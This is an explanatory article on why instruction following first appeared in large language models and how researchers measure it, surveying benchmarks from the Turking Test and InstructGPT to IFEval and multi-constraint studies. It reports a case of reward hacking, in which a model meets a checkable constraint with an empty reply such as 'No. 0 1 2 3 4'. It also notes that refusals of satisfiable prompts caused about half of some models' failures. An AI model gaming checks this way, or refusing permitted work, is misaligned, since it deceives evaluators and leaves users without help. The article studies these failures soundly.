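# Model size and instruction following: why the ability first appeared in the largest language models, and how supervised tuning and human feedback strengthened it

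## What does it mean for a language model to follow an instruction?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks in writing, such as producing a summary and keeping it to two paragraphs if the user sets that limit. Around 2020 to 2022, only the largest models followed instructions at all reliably, and small ones failed most often on instructions with several parts. Developers have since trained much smaller models to do it. Explaining why size mattered so much at first requires knowing what a language model does before anyone trains it on instructions.

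A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token, p(next token | all tokens so far). To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

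A language model calculates with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B). GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. A tuned model has been trained further, for instance on examples that pair an instruction with a good response.

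A prompt is the text that a user supplies. A few-shot prompt contains some worked examples of a task and then a new case, such as three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word without one. A zero-shot prompt describes the task and gives no examples. Few-shot prompts suit a base model well because the model does the task by continuing the pattern. Given a zero-shot instruction, a base model may continue the text without doing the task.

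### Continuing an instruction instead of obeying it

On a web page, the sentence "Write a story about a frog" might come before a story about a frog or, in a list of writing exercises, before another exercise. Next-token training favours one continuation over the other only by how often each occurs in similar text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described predicting the next token on a web page as a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Their paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human demonstrations and preferences.

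"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" includes a prompt, written in French, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 175B replied with three more story prompts, about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their stories, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. None of them included a frog, and the model did not write a story. InstructGPT 175B began a story in which the frog, lost and exhausted, jumps into a time machine and lands in the past on a starry night.

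GPT-3's reply is a reasonable guess at what else would appear on a page containing such a sentence. It is also in French and about time travel, so the model had picked up a good deal from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate the behaviour but did not hand-pick the outputs, so the example shows a kind of failure without showing how common it was. A companion example gives some idea of the frequency. When asked what a list does in a short piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. It answered the question in about half of its attempts.

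### The Turking Test

In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) had already measured how well a base model could follow instructions. They used GPT-2 1.5B, as they had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 but had not yet received it. The test is named after "turkers", the people who do small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some of its tasks were jobs of this kind that researchers had earlier paid people to do to build datasets, while others were far simpler.

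| Instruction | Outputs that followed it |
|---|---|
| From a photo's caption, write one caption that is certainly true, one that might be true and one that is certainly false | 0.4% |
| Write questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph answers | 0.2% |
| Write questions about the highlights of a news story | 4.2% |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition, such as plural nouns that start with a vowel | 3.5% |
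| Write the nth word of a sentence | 2.0% |
| Write the nth character of a sentence | 1.3% |

These scores are low even though the marking was generous. Efrat and Levy tried several wordings of each instruction and kept the one that worked best. They ignored anything the model wrote after a correct answer, and they allowed an introductory phrase such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:". Where either greedy decoding or sampling might work, they ran both and reported the better result. On the nth-word task, always writing "the" would have scored 6.4%, compared with the model's 2.0%. On the character task, always writing "e" would have scored 13.8%.

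GPT-2's errors are more informative than its scores. In 46% of the nth-word outputs and 59% of the nth-character outputs, it repeated the sentence or the whole instruction. In the caption task, 19% of outputs kept writing instructions, and another 17% extended the caption. The instructions for the news task ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions, yet 49% of outputs contained at least one such question. These errors are a cruder form of the frog-story failure, in a much smaller model.

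Because the test covered only one model, it could not show whether size was the cause. Efrat and Levy did not settle whether a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, would do better. They also raised the possibility that models might need some grounding beyond text before they can follow instructions at all.

### Ability, obedience and intent

People use "following instructions" for at least three things, and a model can have one of them without the others.

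One is ability at the underlying task. A model that cannot count to seven will not find the seventh word of a sentence. The nth-character task is especially awkward because the model receives tokens, which often cover several letters, so some of that failure may have little to do with instructions. Efrat and Levy partly separated the two for the dataset-building tasks by counting an output as "form consistent" if it was wrong for the given input but would have been correct for another. Three captions that fit together but describe the wrong photo would pass. Only 12% of outputs passed for the caption task, 6% for the Wikipedia task and 22% for the news task, so most of GPT-2's failures were not recognisable attempts at the task. GPT-3's answers about code point to a different problem. It answered correctly on half its attempts, so it had at least some of the ability but did not use it reliably.

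Another meaning is obedience to explicit constraints. A constraint is one checkable requirement in an instruction, such as a length limit or a word to include. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the constraints in a user's input from the request, which is the task, and gives an example of a model meeting a constraint while neglecting the request. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent Chinese model, received a question alone, it gave a substantial explanation that a panel of AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the input also required it to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This reply received full credit from the program that checked the constraint, but the judges rated it 2.00. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as satisfying the explicit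 constraints while still performing the task, so the second reply would not qualify.

In the remaining sense, a model follows an instruction when it does what the user meant. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to act on a user's "explicit intentions", such as the instruction itself, and on "implicit intentions", such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or harmful output. The user may not state the task. Someone who wants a story about a frog can ask for one, give two frog stories as examples, or type the first lines of one for the model to continue. In each case, the labelers (the contractors who wrote and rated responses) had to work out what the user wanted.

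InstructGPT sometimes followed the wording of a request without serving the user's purpose. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain to come out of its altered state. That answer served the user poorly. Explicit and implicit intentions can also conflict, for example when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) calls for models to understand intentions that specific instructions leave out. The spec itself, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also rejects a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants.

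### How researchers measure it

The choice of measure decides which of these senses a score reflects.

Human preference is the broadest measure. People see two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues used this as their main measure, and also had labelers rate each response's quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, including whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction. In principle, human raters can take the prompt writer's intent into account. But these labelers had not written the prompts and could only infer that intent from the text. They also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

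Part of that disagreement is probably taste. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier preference datasets in which annotators agreed 66% and 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. The paper's own benchmark, LLMBar, contains pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other does not, although the one that does not often has a more engaging tone. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of these pairs. The comparison is imperfect because Zeng and colleagues removed or rewrote pairs with no objectively better response, but it suggests that people agree much more on whether a response followed an instruction than on which response they like. A preference rate mixes these two judgments, which matters for interpreting the InstructGPT results.

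Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use another language model as the judge. An engaging tone can mislead these judges too. On ordinary LLMBar pairs, GPT-4 with a simple prompt chose correctly 93.5% of the time. On pairs designed to be misleading, its accuracy fell to 73.1%, and better prompting raised it to 82.8%. Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, though ChatGPT's low score is partly due to how the pairs were selected, because Zeng and colleagues had filtered out candidate pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly.

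Those are 2023 models, and judges have improved, but *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still found a gap between judges and humans. It tested how well 22 judges ranked several responses to each of 842 instructions. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.609 on Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference order and 0 means no relation to it. Humans scored 0.755. The judges' main weakness was spotting violated constraints. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, Gemini-3-Pro got 0.909 for constraints that a response had met and 0.681 for those it had violated. Humans also scored lower on violated constraints, at 0.744 against 0.923 for met ones, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the task.

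Judges do better with narrower questions. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), a small model, GPT-4o-mini, scored responses against one constraint at a time, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.82. This figure can't be compared directly with a rank correlation, but it is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that scoring each constraint separately works better than comparing whole responses.

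A program can replace the judge if the constraint is simple enough. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark scored this way, with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a keyword repeated a set number of times, no commas, or a reply entirely in lowercase. The checks cost almost nothing and give everyone the same result. Researchers can count either the individual constraints met or the responses that meet all of their constraints.

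Even instructions that a program can check have edge cases. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. The loose check also tests versions of the response without the formatting marks, without the first line or without the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. It accepts the email, but it can also accept a response that exceeds its word limit if removing the first line brings it under the limit.

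The larger problem is that a program cannot check some instructions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a harder program-checked benchmark. The paper acknowledges that many of the constraints real users set have no easily verifiable answer, and that IFBench's own constraints can seem contrived.

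These programs also don't check whether the response did the task. When Yoon and colleagues compared leading models on IFBench, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers to the request. All the models in this comparison answered well without the constraints, so lack of ability does not explain the worse answers. The quality ratings come from AI judges, which can be unreliable, but a drop from 9.33 to 2.00 is hard to attribute to a judge's preferences. Goldstein and colleagues address the problem by scoring required content along with the formal constraints, so that a perfectly formatted response with no content scores close to zero. No simple program can check content, so they use a model judge, whose F1 against human annotators was 0.73.

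## How do small and large models differ when given the same instruction?

The Turking Test covered only one model. To isolate the effect of size, researchers give the same prompt to models that differ mainly in their number of parameters. Larger models usually follow the instruction more often, but they have done worse than small ones on some instructions. Researchers can measure these differences more easily than they can explain them.

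### Early comparisons

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wanted a simple way to make a base model behave like an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's request. Each conversation shows a polite and accurate assistant helping a human. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

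To see whether the prompt harmed other abilities, Askell and colleagues gave two sets of Python programming problems, with and without the prompt, to versions of the models with extra training on code. With the prompt, the smaller models solved clearly fewer problems, while the 13B and 52B models solved more. Askell and colleagues suggested that the prompt confused the small models, but did not test this. On a third test, predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size.

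The prompt also affected toxicity differently in small and large models. Without it, larger models produced more toxic text, according to an automated classifier, but with it, toxicity appeared to fall as size increased. None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant declining to do something harmful, so the larger models seem to have learned a role from the examples and applied it to new cases. Because a set of examples is not an instruction, these results are better evidence of how models use a long context than of how well they follow instructions.

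Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, gave instruction-tuned models explicit instructions for sorting texts into two categories. They varied the verbalizer, which is the mapping from categories to the words the models had to answer with. For a positive film review, the natural labels were "positive", "1" and "yes". The neutral labels were unrelated to the task, such as "foo" or "lake", and the reversed labels were "negative", "0" and "no".

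The experiment covered nine datasets and four groups of models: Flan-T5 (80M to 11B), OPT-IML (1.3B and 30B), Vicuna (7B and 13B) and a series of OpenAI models ending in GPT-4, some of unknown size. Larger models generally did better with both natural and neutral labels. Neutral labels somewhat reduced the smaller models' accuracy but made almost no difference to the strongest OpenAI models.

With reversed labels, the groups no longer shared a trend. The Vicuna and OpenAI models improved with size, OPT-IML got worse, and Flan-T5 got worse before it got better. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML also scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were mostly giving the label that the instruction had ruled out rather than guessing.

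Performance depended on the task as well as the model's size. When the labels' full names were swapped, GPT-4 lost 5 points on film reviews and 99 points on SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Li and colleagues suspected that reversing a label is harder when choosing it takes more reasoning. Each figure comes from only 100 examples, but a 94-point difference is too large to be chance.

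In an earlier experiment, larger models were worse at following negated prompts, which ask for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending instead of a good one. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested such prompts on nine datasets. GPT-3 got worse as it grew from 350M to 175B parameters, and the larger OPT, T0 and InstructGPT models also did worse than the smaller ones. GPT-3's average score over the ordinary and negated prompts stayed at about 50% at every size, as it would if the model gave the same answer to both. Three 13-year-olds beat the best method by about 31 points on this average.

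### The Qwen3.5 experiment

By 2026 the trend on this kind of instruction had reversed. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8B to 27B. The models share an architecture and a training recipe, so they differ mainly in size.

Farajidizaji and Raina gave each model every item twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with a changed one. The changed instruction was to pick an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, give the opposite label for texts with a positive or negative sentiment, and return twice the answer to arithmetic word problems. They wrote three versions of every instruction and averaged the results. They turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

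Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR). It counts only items that the model got right under the ordinary instruction, and gives the share of these for which the model still returned the original correct answer under the changed one:

IFFR = P(original correct answer under the changed instruction | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. When told to pick an incorrect option, it still picks the correct one for 60 of those 80 questions, and for 5 of the other 20. Its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%. Counting all 100 questions would give 65%, but would include the 20 that the model could not answer in the first place, where it might avoid the correct option by luck.

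| Failure rate (%) | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pick an incorrect option* | | | | | |
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| *Give the opposite sentiment* | | | | | |
| Multi-class Sentiment (informal posts) | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
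| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| *Double the answer* | | | | | |
| MAWPS | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

On multiple-choice questions, the 27B model nearly always avoided the correct option, while the two smallest models usually chose it. The sentiment results are the best evidence that the small models' failure is not just a lack of ability at the task. Under the ordinary instruction, the 0.8B model labelled between 82% and 93% of the texts correctly, not far behind the 27B model's 90% to 99%. It could tell positive from negative but hardly ever reversed the label.

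The failure rate measures only how often a model gives the original answer. A model that chose at random would fail 25% of the time on multiple choice and 50% on sentiment, so the smallest models do far worse than chance. In arithmetic, any wrong number counts as following the instruction, even if it isn't twice the original answer. The 2B model's failure rates of 21% to 24% are therefore probably too low. It solved only 6% to 55% of these problems when asked normally, so some of its apparent successes may be arithmetic errors.

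MultiArith is the main exception to the downward trend, with the rate rising from 5.19% at 9B to 17.73% at 27B. The 27B model solved about 97% of the 180 problems normally but failed to double roughly 31 of the answers, compared with about 7 for the 9B model. A few odd problems can't explain that many failures, although the result also varied with the wording. The 0.8B model solved only 8.70% of the problems, or about 16, so its rate of 60.69% is based on very few problems. It produced the original answer more often when told to double it (14.81% of problems) than when asked for it directly.

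Wording mattered most for the middle sizes. On FinancialPhraseBank, the rate at which the 9B model followed the instruction had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three versions, which requires a gap of at least 80 points between the highest and lowest rates. Since the average was 57%, the model must have followed one version nearly every time, failed on another nearly every time, or both. The 27B model was much steadier, with a standard deviation of about one point. The two smallest models also varied little on the same dataset, with standard deviations of about three points each, because they failed on nearly every item whichever version they received.

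### Is a learned default the cause?

These results suggest that models learn to give the correct answer by default, and that only large ones can override this default when an instruction requires something else. The default would come from training, where a question is nearly always followed by an attempt at the correct answer. Farajidizaji and Raina describe the failures as a return to the usual task, but they acknowledge that their measures show when models fail and not why.

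The explanation accounts for the one-sided errors. A model merely confused by "pick an incorrect option" should choose the correct option about a quarter of the time, but the 2B model chose it for 98% of the RACE-Middle questions it could answer. The explanation also fits the below-chance scores in the reversed-label experiment.

Another possible explanation is that the small models had too little computation to follow the instruction. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, a program read the scores for the permitted answers from a single forward pass, which is one run of the calculation that produces the next token, rather than having the models write answers. In that run, a model might have to work out the correct option, register that the instruction excludes it, and favour another letter. The calculation passes through a fixed series of layers, each working on the output of the one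 before. Smaller models generally have fewer or narrower layers, so a small model might find the correct option but have no computation left to avoid it. Its output would look the same as that of a model that ignored the instruction.

A model does not need to know the correct option to follow an instruction to choose a wrong one, because choosing a letter at random would cut the failure rate to 25%. The small models failed more often than that. However, one version of the instruction told them to determine the correct option first and then select a different one, so a model that gave the correct option may have completed only the first step. The scores alone don't show whether a model did this or ignored the instruction.

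*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) helps explain the shape of the results by treating the task of answering negated questions as a combination of two abilities. One question was "Child does not want?", where the options were "love" and "marriage" and the correct answer was "marriage". The first ability, answering the original question without "not", improved steadily with model size. The second, telling the negated question from the original, stayed low and then rose sharply at a certain size.

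Below that size, improving at the first ability lowers the score, because the model gives the original answer more reliably and that answer is now wrong. Above it, the same knowledge helps, so the score falls and then rises as models grow. A study that includes only models below the turning point will find that larger models do worse, as Jang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues also found that better prompts and further training moved the turning point to smaller sizes, which may be why a 27B model in 2026 could do what a 175B model in 2022 could not.

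The same pattern would explain why the 2B Qwen3.5 model failed more often than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice datasets. The smaller model chose the correct option less reliably, on only 57% to 70% of the questions, so a change in the prompt could more easily shift its answer to another letter. Its lower failure rate need not mean that it was better at following the instruction.

### Letting the model write out its steps

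If small models fell short only because they were limited to a single forward pass, they should largely catch up once they can write out their reasoning. The evidence from several experiments is mixed.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that conflict with habits models acquire in training. In one category, a model receives a set of easy questions and must answer a stated number correctly and the rest incorrectly. In English, the instruct version of Qwen3-30B, which answers without a thinking stage, scored 14%, and the thinking version scored 57%. The two versions of Qwen3-235B scored 22% and 58%. In Chinese, thinking raised the smaller model's score from 6% to 93% and the larger one's from 20% to 95%.

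Here, increasing the number of parameters almost eightfold helped much less than letting the model reason first. The instruct and thinking versions may also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference between them. Thinking also lowered some scores. When a multiple-choice question had no correct option, the model was supposed to point this out, and the 235B model's English score on this task fell from 35% to 6% with thinking. Still, the results for deliberate mistakes show that a large model can fail because it doesn't write out its reasoning first, and they make it likely that the Qwen3.5 failure rates would have been lower with thinking on.

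Written reasoning was not enough to make smaller and older models follow the reversed label names. When Li and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rose above chance, but the largest Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models (11B, 13B and 30B) remained below it because they still mostly gave the usual label.

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of instructions that modify an answer. Models were given multiple-choice questions and told to alter the correct answer, for example by printing it in capitals, reversing its letters or adding one if it was a number. Other instructions applied to the incorrect options, such as sorting them. The models were all instruction-tuned, ranged from 1B to 405B parameters and reasoned step by step before answering. A program then compared the final answer with the expected text.

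| Model | Score when giving the option's letter | Average relative drop with a modifying instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.36 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.79 | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.10 | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.83 | 41.0% |
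| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 36.2% |

The difference between small and large models looks larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 0.33 on average and the 72B model lost 0.30, but the small model started at only 0.36 and ended near zero, while the large one still scored about 0.5. A fairer comparison is between the 14B and 32B models, which could answer almost the same number of questions. The 14B model lost over half of its score and the 32B model lost about two-fifths, so some of the gap remains when models have similar knowledge and can write out their steps.

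Not all of these failures involve a learned default. Reversing the letters of a word is difficult for a program that works with tokens, and a small model may be unable to do it however it is instructed. Giving the text of the correct option instead of its letter requires much less skill. Even so, this instruction lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 0.20, more than half, and the 72B model's by only 0.04. The trend was uneven, since the 14B model's score also fell by 0.20 and the 7B model's rose by 0.11. Murthy and colleagues found that some models kept giving the letter, as expected if they were following a learned default, and that others wrote out their reasoning without reaching an answer.

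Some instructions did not apply to the question, such as adding one to an answer that was not a number. They should have changed nothing, but scores fell by 5% to 20% in every size group, including the large models. Together, the experiments suggest that the single forward pass exaggerates the failures of small models but accounts for only part of the gap between small and large models.

### What happens inside the models

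A learned default should leave traces in a model's internal calculations, and researchers have begun to look for them. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured how strongly a word's usual meaning interferes with a new one. A prompt might say that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then ask for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favors "hospital". A control prompt assigns the definition "forest" to a word with no strong link to either answer, such as "class".

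In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the log probability of "forest" exceeded that of "hospital" by 16.78 in the control and by 8.03 when the defined word was "doctor". The usual meaning of "doctor" had removed about half of the margin, but "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so the model would have answered correctly. All 11 models in the experiment, from 1B to 9B parameters, showed some interference on average. After allowing for other differences, the interference was weaker in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. For most kinds of redefinition, it was stronger when the model more strongly preferred the usual answer.

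This supports the idea of a learned default, but one that varies in strength and that small models can sometimes override. In five models with 1B to 2B parameters, Wang also copied internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from the control prompt into the conflicting one. Copying them at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question restored almost the whole margin. When the activations for the new meaning came from an unrelated item, the usual answer still became less likely, but the right answer also lost support and the margin did not recover. To follow the definition, the model had to both suppress the old meaning and keep the new one available. This part of the experiment used only words redefined as their opposites, the one group in which a stronger preference did not predict more interference, so it cannot show why some defaults are harder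 to override.

Picking an incorrect option in one forward pass may also require a model to represent the correct answer without writing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the Claude models it tested represented a word internally when instructed to think about it. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it could no longer affect the output. In the older Claude 3 models, it did not fade. This compares model generations, not sizes, so it shows only that models differ in how well they keep a thought out of their text.

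Other work suggests that a model's choice between conflicting instructions can often be predicted before it writes anything. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicts between a system prompt, which carries a developer's standing instructions, and a user's request. A simple classifier used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.97, compared with about 0.80 for predictions from surface features of the prompts. These results do not show what caused the choice, but they suggest that some failures to obey are settled before the model writes its first token.

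However, small models do not always stick to what they learned in training. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight film reviews with their sentiment labels swapped, and then a new review to classify. Its accuracy fell from 90% without examples to 47% with them, so it followed the swapped labels about half the time. The written instruction still asked for ordinary classification, so it is unclear which answer counts as following instructions, but the examples clearly weakened the model's tendency to label reviews as it had learned to in training.

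*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that the prompt swayed small models more than large ones. Models received a maths problem with a worked solution that had correct steps but ended in a wrong answer. Models of 3B to 8B parameters adopted the wrong answer in 47% to 100% of cases, a 14B model did so in about 30%, and 32B models almost never did. The larger models used the correct steps and disregarded the false conclusion. Small models may tend to go with whichever answer is most readily available, whether it comes from training or from the prompt, and be worse at using the rest of the prompt to reject it. This fits the results better than the idea that they are simply bound to their defaults, which would have made the prompt influence them less.

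## Why do instructions with several parts separate strong models from weak ones?

A user who asks for a two-paragraph story in French with no commas has given an instruction with four parts. A response that meets three of the four constraints may be useless to that user, although it shows some ability to follow instructions. Researchers therefore report both the per-constraint rate, which is the share of individual constraints met, and the all-constraints rate, which is the share of responses that meet every constraint. If a model answers ten prompts with five constraints each and misses one constraint every time, its per-constraint rate is 80% and its all-constraints rate is zero.

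### How small differences compound

Suppose that a model meets each part of an instruction with probability p, and that success on one part has no effect on the others. It meets two parts with probability p × p, and each further part multiplies the result by p again. For k parts:

P(all k parts met) = p^k

| Probability per part | 1 part | 3 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts | Parts at which success first falls below half |
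|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 35 |

With five parts, raising a model's chance of following each part from 0.70 to 0.90 raises its chance of following all five from 0.17 to 0.59. Raising the chance for each part to 0.98 brings the chance of complete success to 0.90. Someone who counted only complete successes would see the first improvement as a change from usually failing to usually succeeding, although reliability on each part had grown by less than a third. This is one reason researchers dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow.

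The last column comes from solving the formula for k, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does for tasks with many steps. A model with accuracy p on each step has probability s of completing a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, that is about 34 steps when p is 0.98 and about 69 when p is 0.99, so this gain of one percentage point per step roughly doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time.

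The number of parts also affects how far apart two models appear. A model that follows each part with probability 0.90 and another that does so with probability 0.80 differ by 10 points on a single part. The gap grows to about 27 points for instructions with six or seven parts, but is only 11 points for instructions with twenty, where both models usually fail.

### Each part also gets harder

The formula assumes that p stays the same however many parts the instruction has. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by adding between one and ten compatible instructions that a program could check to 216 writing tasks from IFEval. This kept the task the same while the number of instructions grew.

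They then predicted how often six models would follow all the instructions in a prompt by multiplying the success rates for the separate instructions. When they used the rates for each instruction given alone, their predictions for ten instructions were off by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the rates for the same instructions given together with nine others, the average error was 0.02. Multiplication therefore works well, but only with success rates measured when the instructions are given together.

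A second set of prompts asked for short Python programs that obeyed up to six style rules. In the most extreme case, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines under a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2% on the same rule. The programs still passed their functional tests about as often as before, so the extra rules did not harm the underlying task. Harada and colleagues do not know why a rule becomes so much harder to follow when others are added.

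Adding a part therefore lowers the rate at which a model meets all the constraints, because it adds another factor to the product and makes the existing factors smaller.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. One prompt asked for a short essay about renewable energy that never used the letter "e", had exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contained no word longer than eight letters, and included the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs filtered out combinations of constraints that no text could satisfy and ran 369,753 checks across all the responses.

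The average per-constraint rate fell smoothly as the number of constraints, k, increased:

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint reduced the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-constraints rate fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

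| Model | Per-constraint rate (%) | All-constraints rate (%) | Constraints at which the all-constraints rate first falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 39.4 | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6 | 31.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6 | 24.1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6 | 23.2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4 | 22.4 | 3 |
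| GPT-5.2 | 34.0 | 18.8 | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.4 | 17.3 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.4 | 15.0 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 45.7 | 12.6 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6 | 11.6 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 42.7 | 11.3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 1 |

The rates in the table combine results for all numbers of constraints. Many of the constraints are much stranger than what users normally ask for, such as sentence lengths that form a palindrome, so a threshold of two or three constraints does not mean these models fail on ordinary three-part requests.

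The ranking is also less secure than the overall decline. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning, while Claude 4.7 Opus could write 16,384. It ranked second with that limit but had ranked tenth with the smaller one. A larger limit also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro lost many points to refusals, which made up about half of their failures on possible prompts. The checking programs also made mistakes. They rejected some correctly ordered lists because of their formatting, and 82% of the responses that passed the constraint on code blocks had left the blocks empty.

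Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were mostly unrelated. The correlation between failures, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, averaged 0.067 across pairs of constraints. The few strong correlations mostly involved constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule about the sentence count and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a given word. Almost no pair of constraints was easier to meet together than apart, so choosing a convenient combination would not help much.

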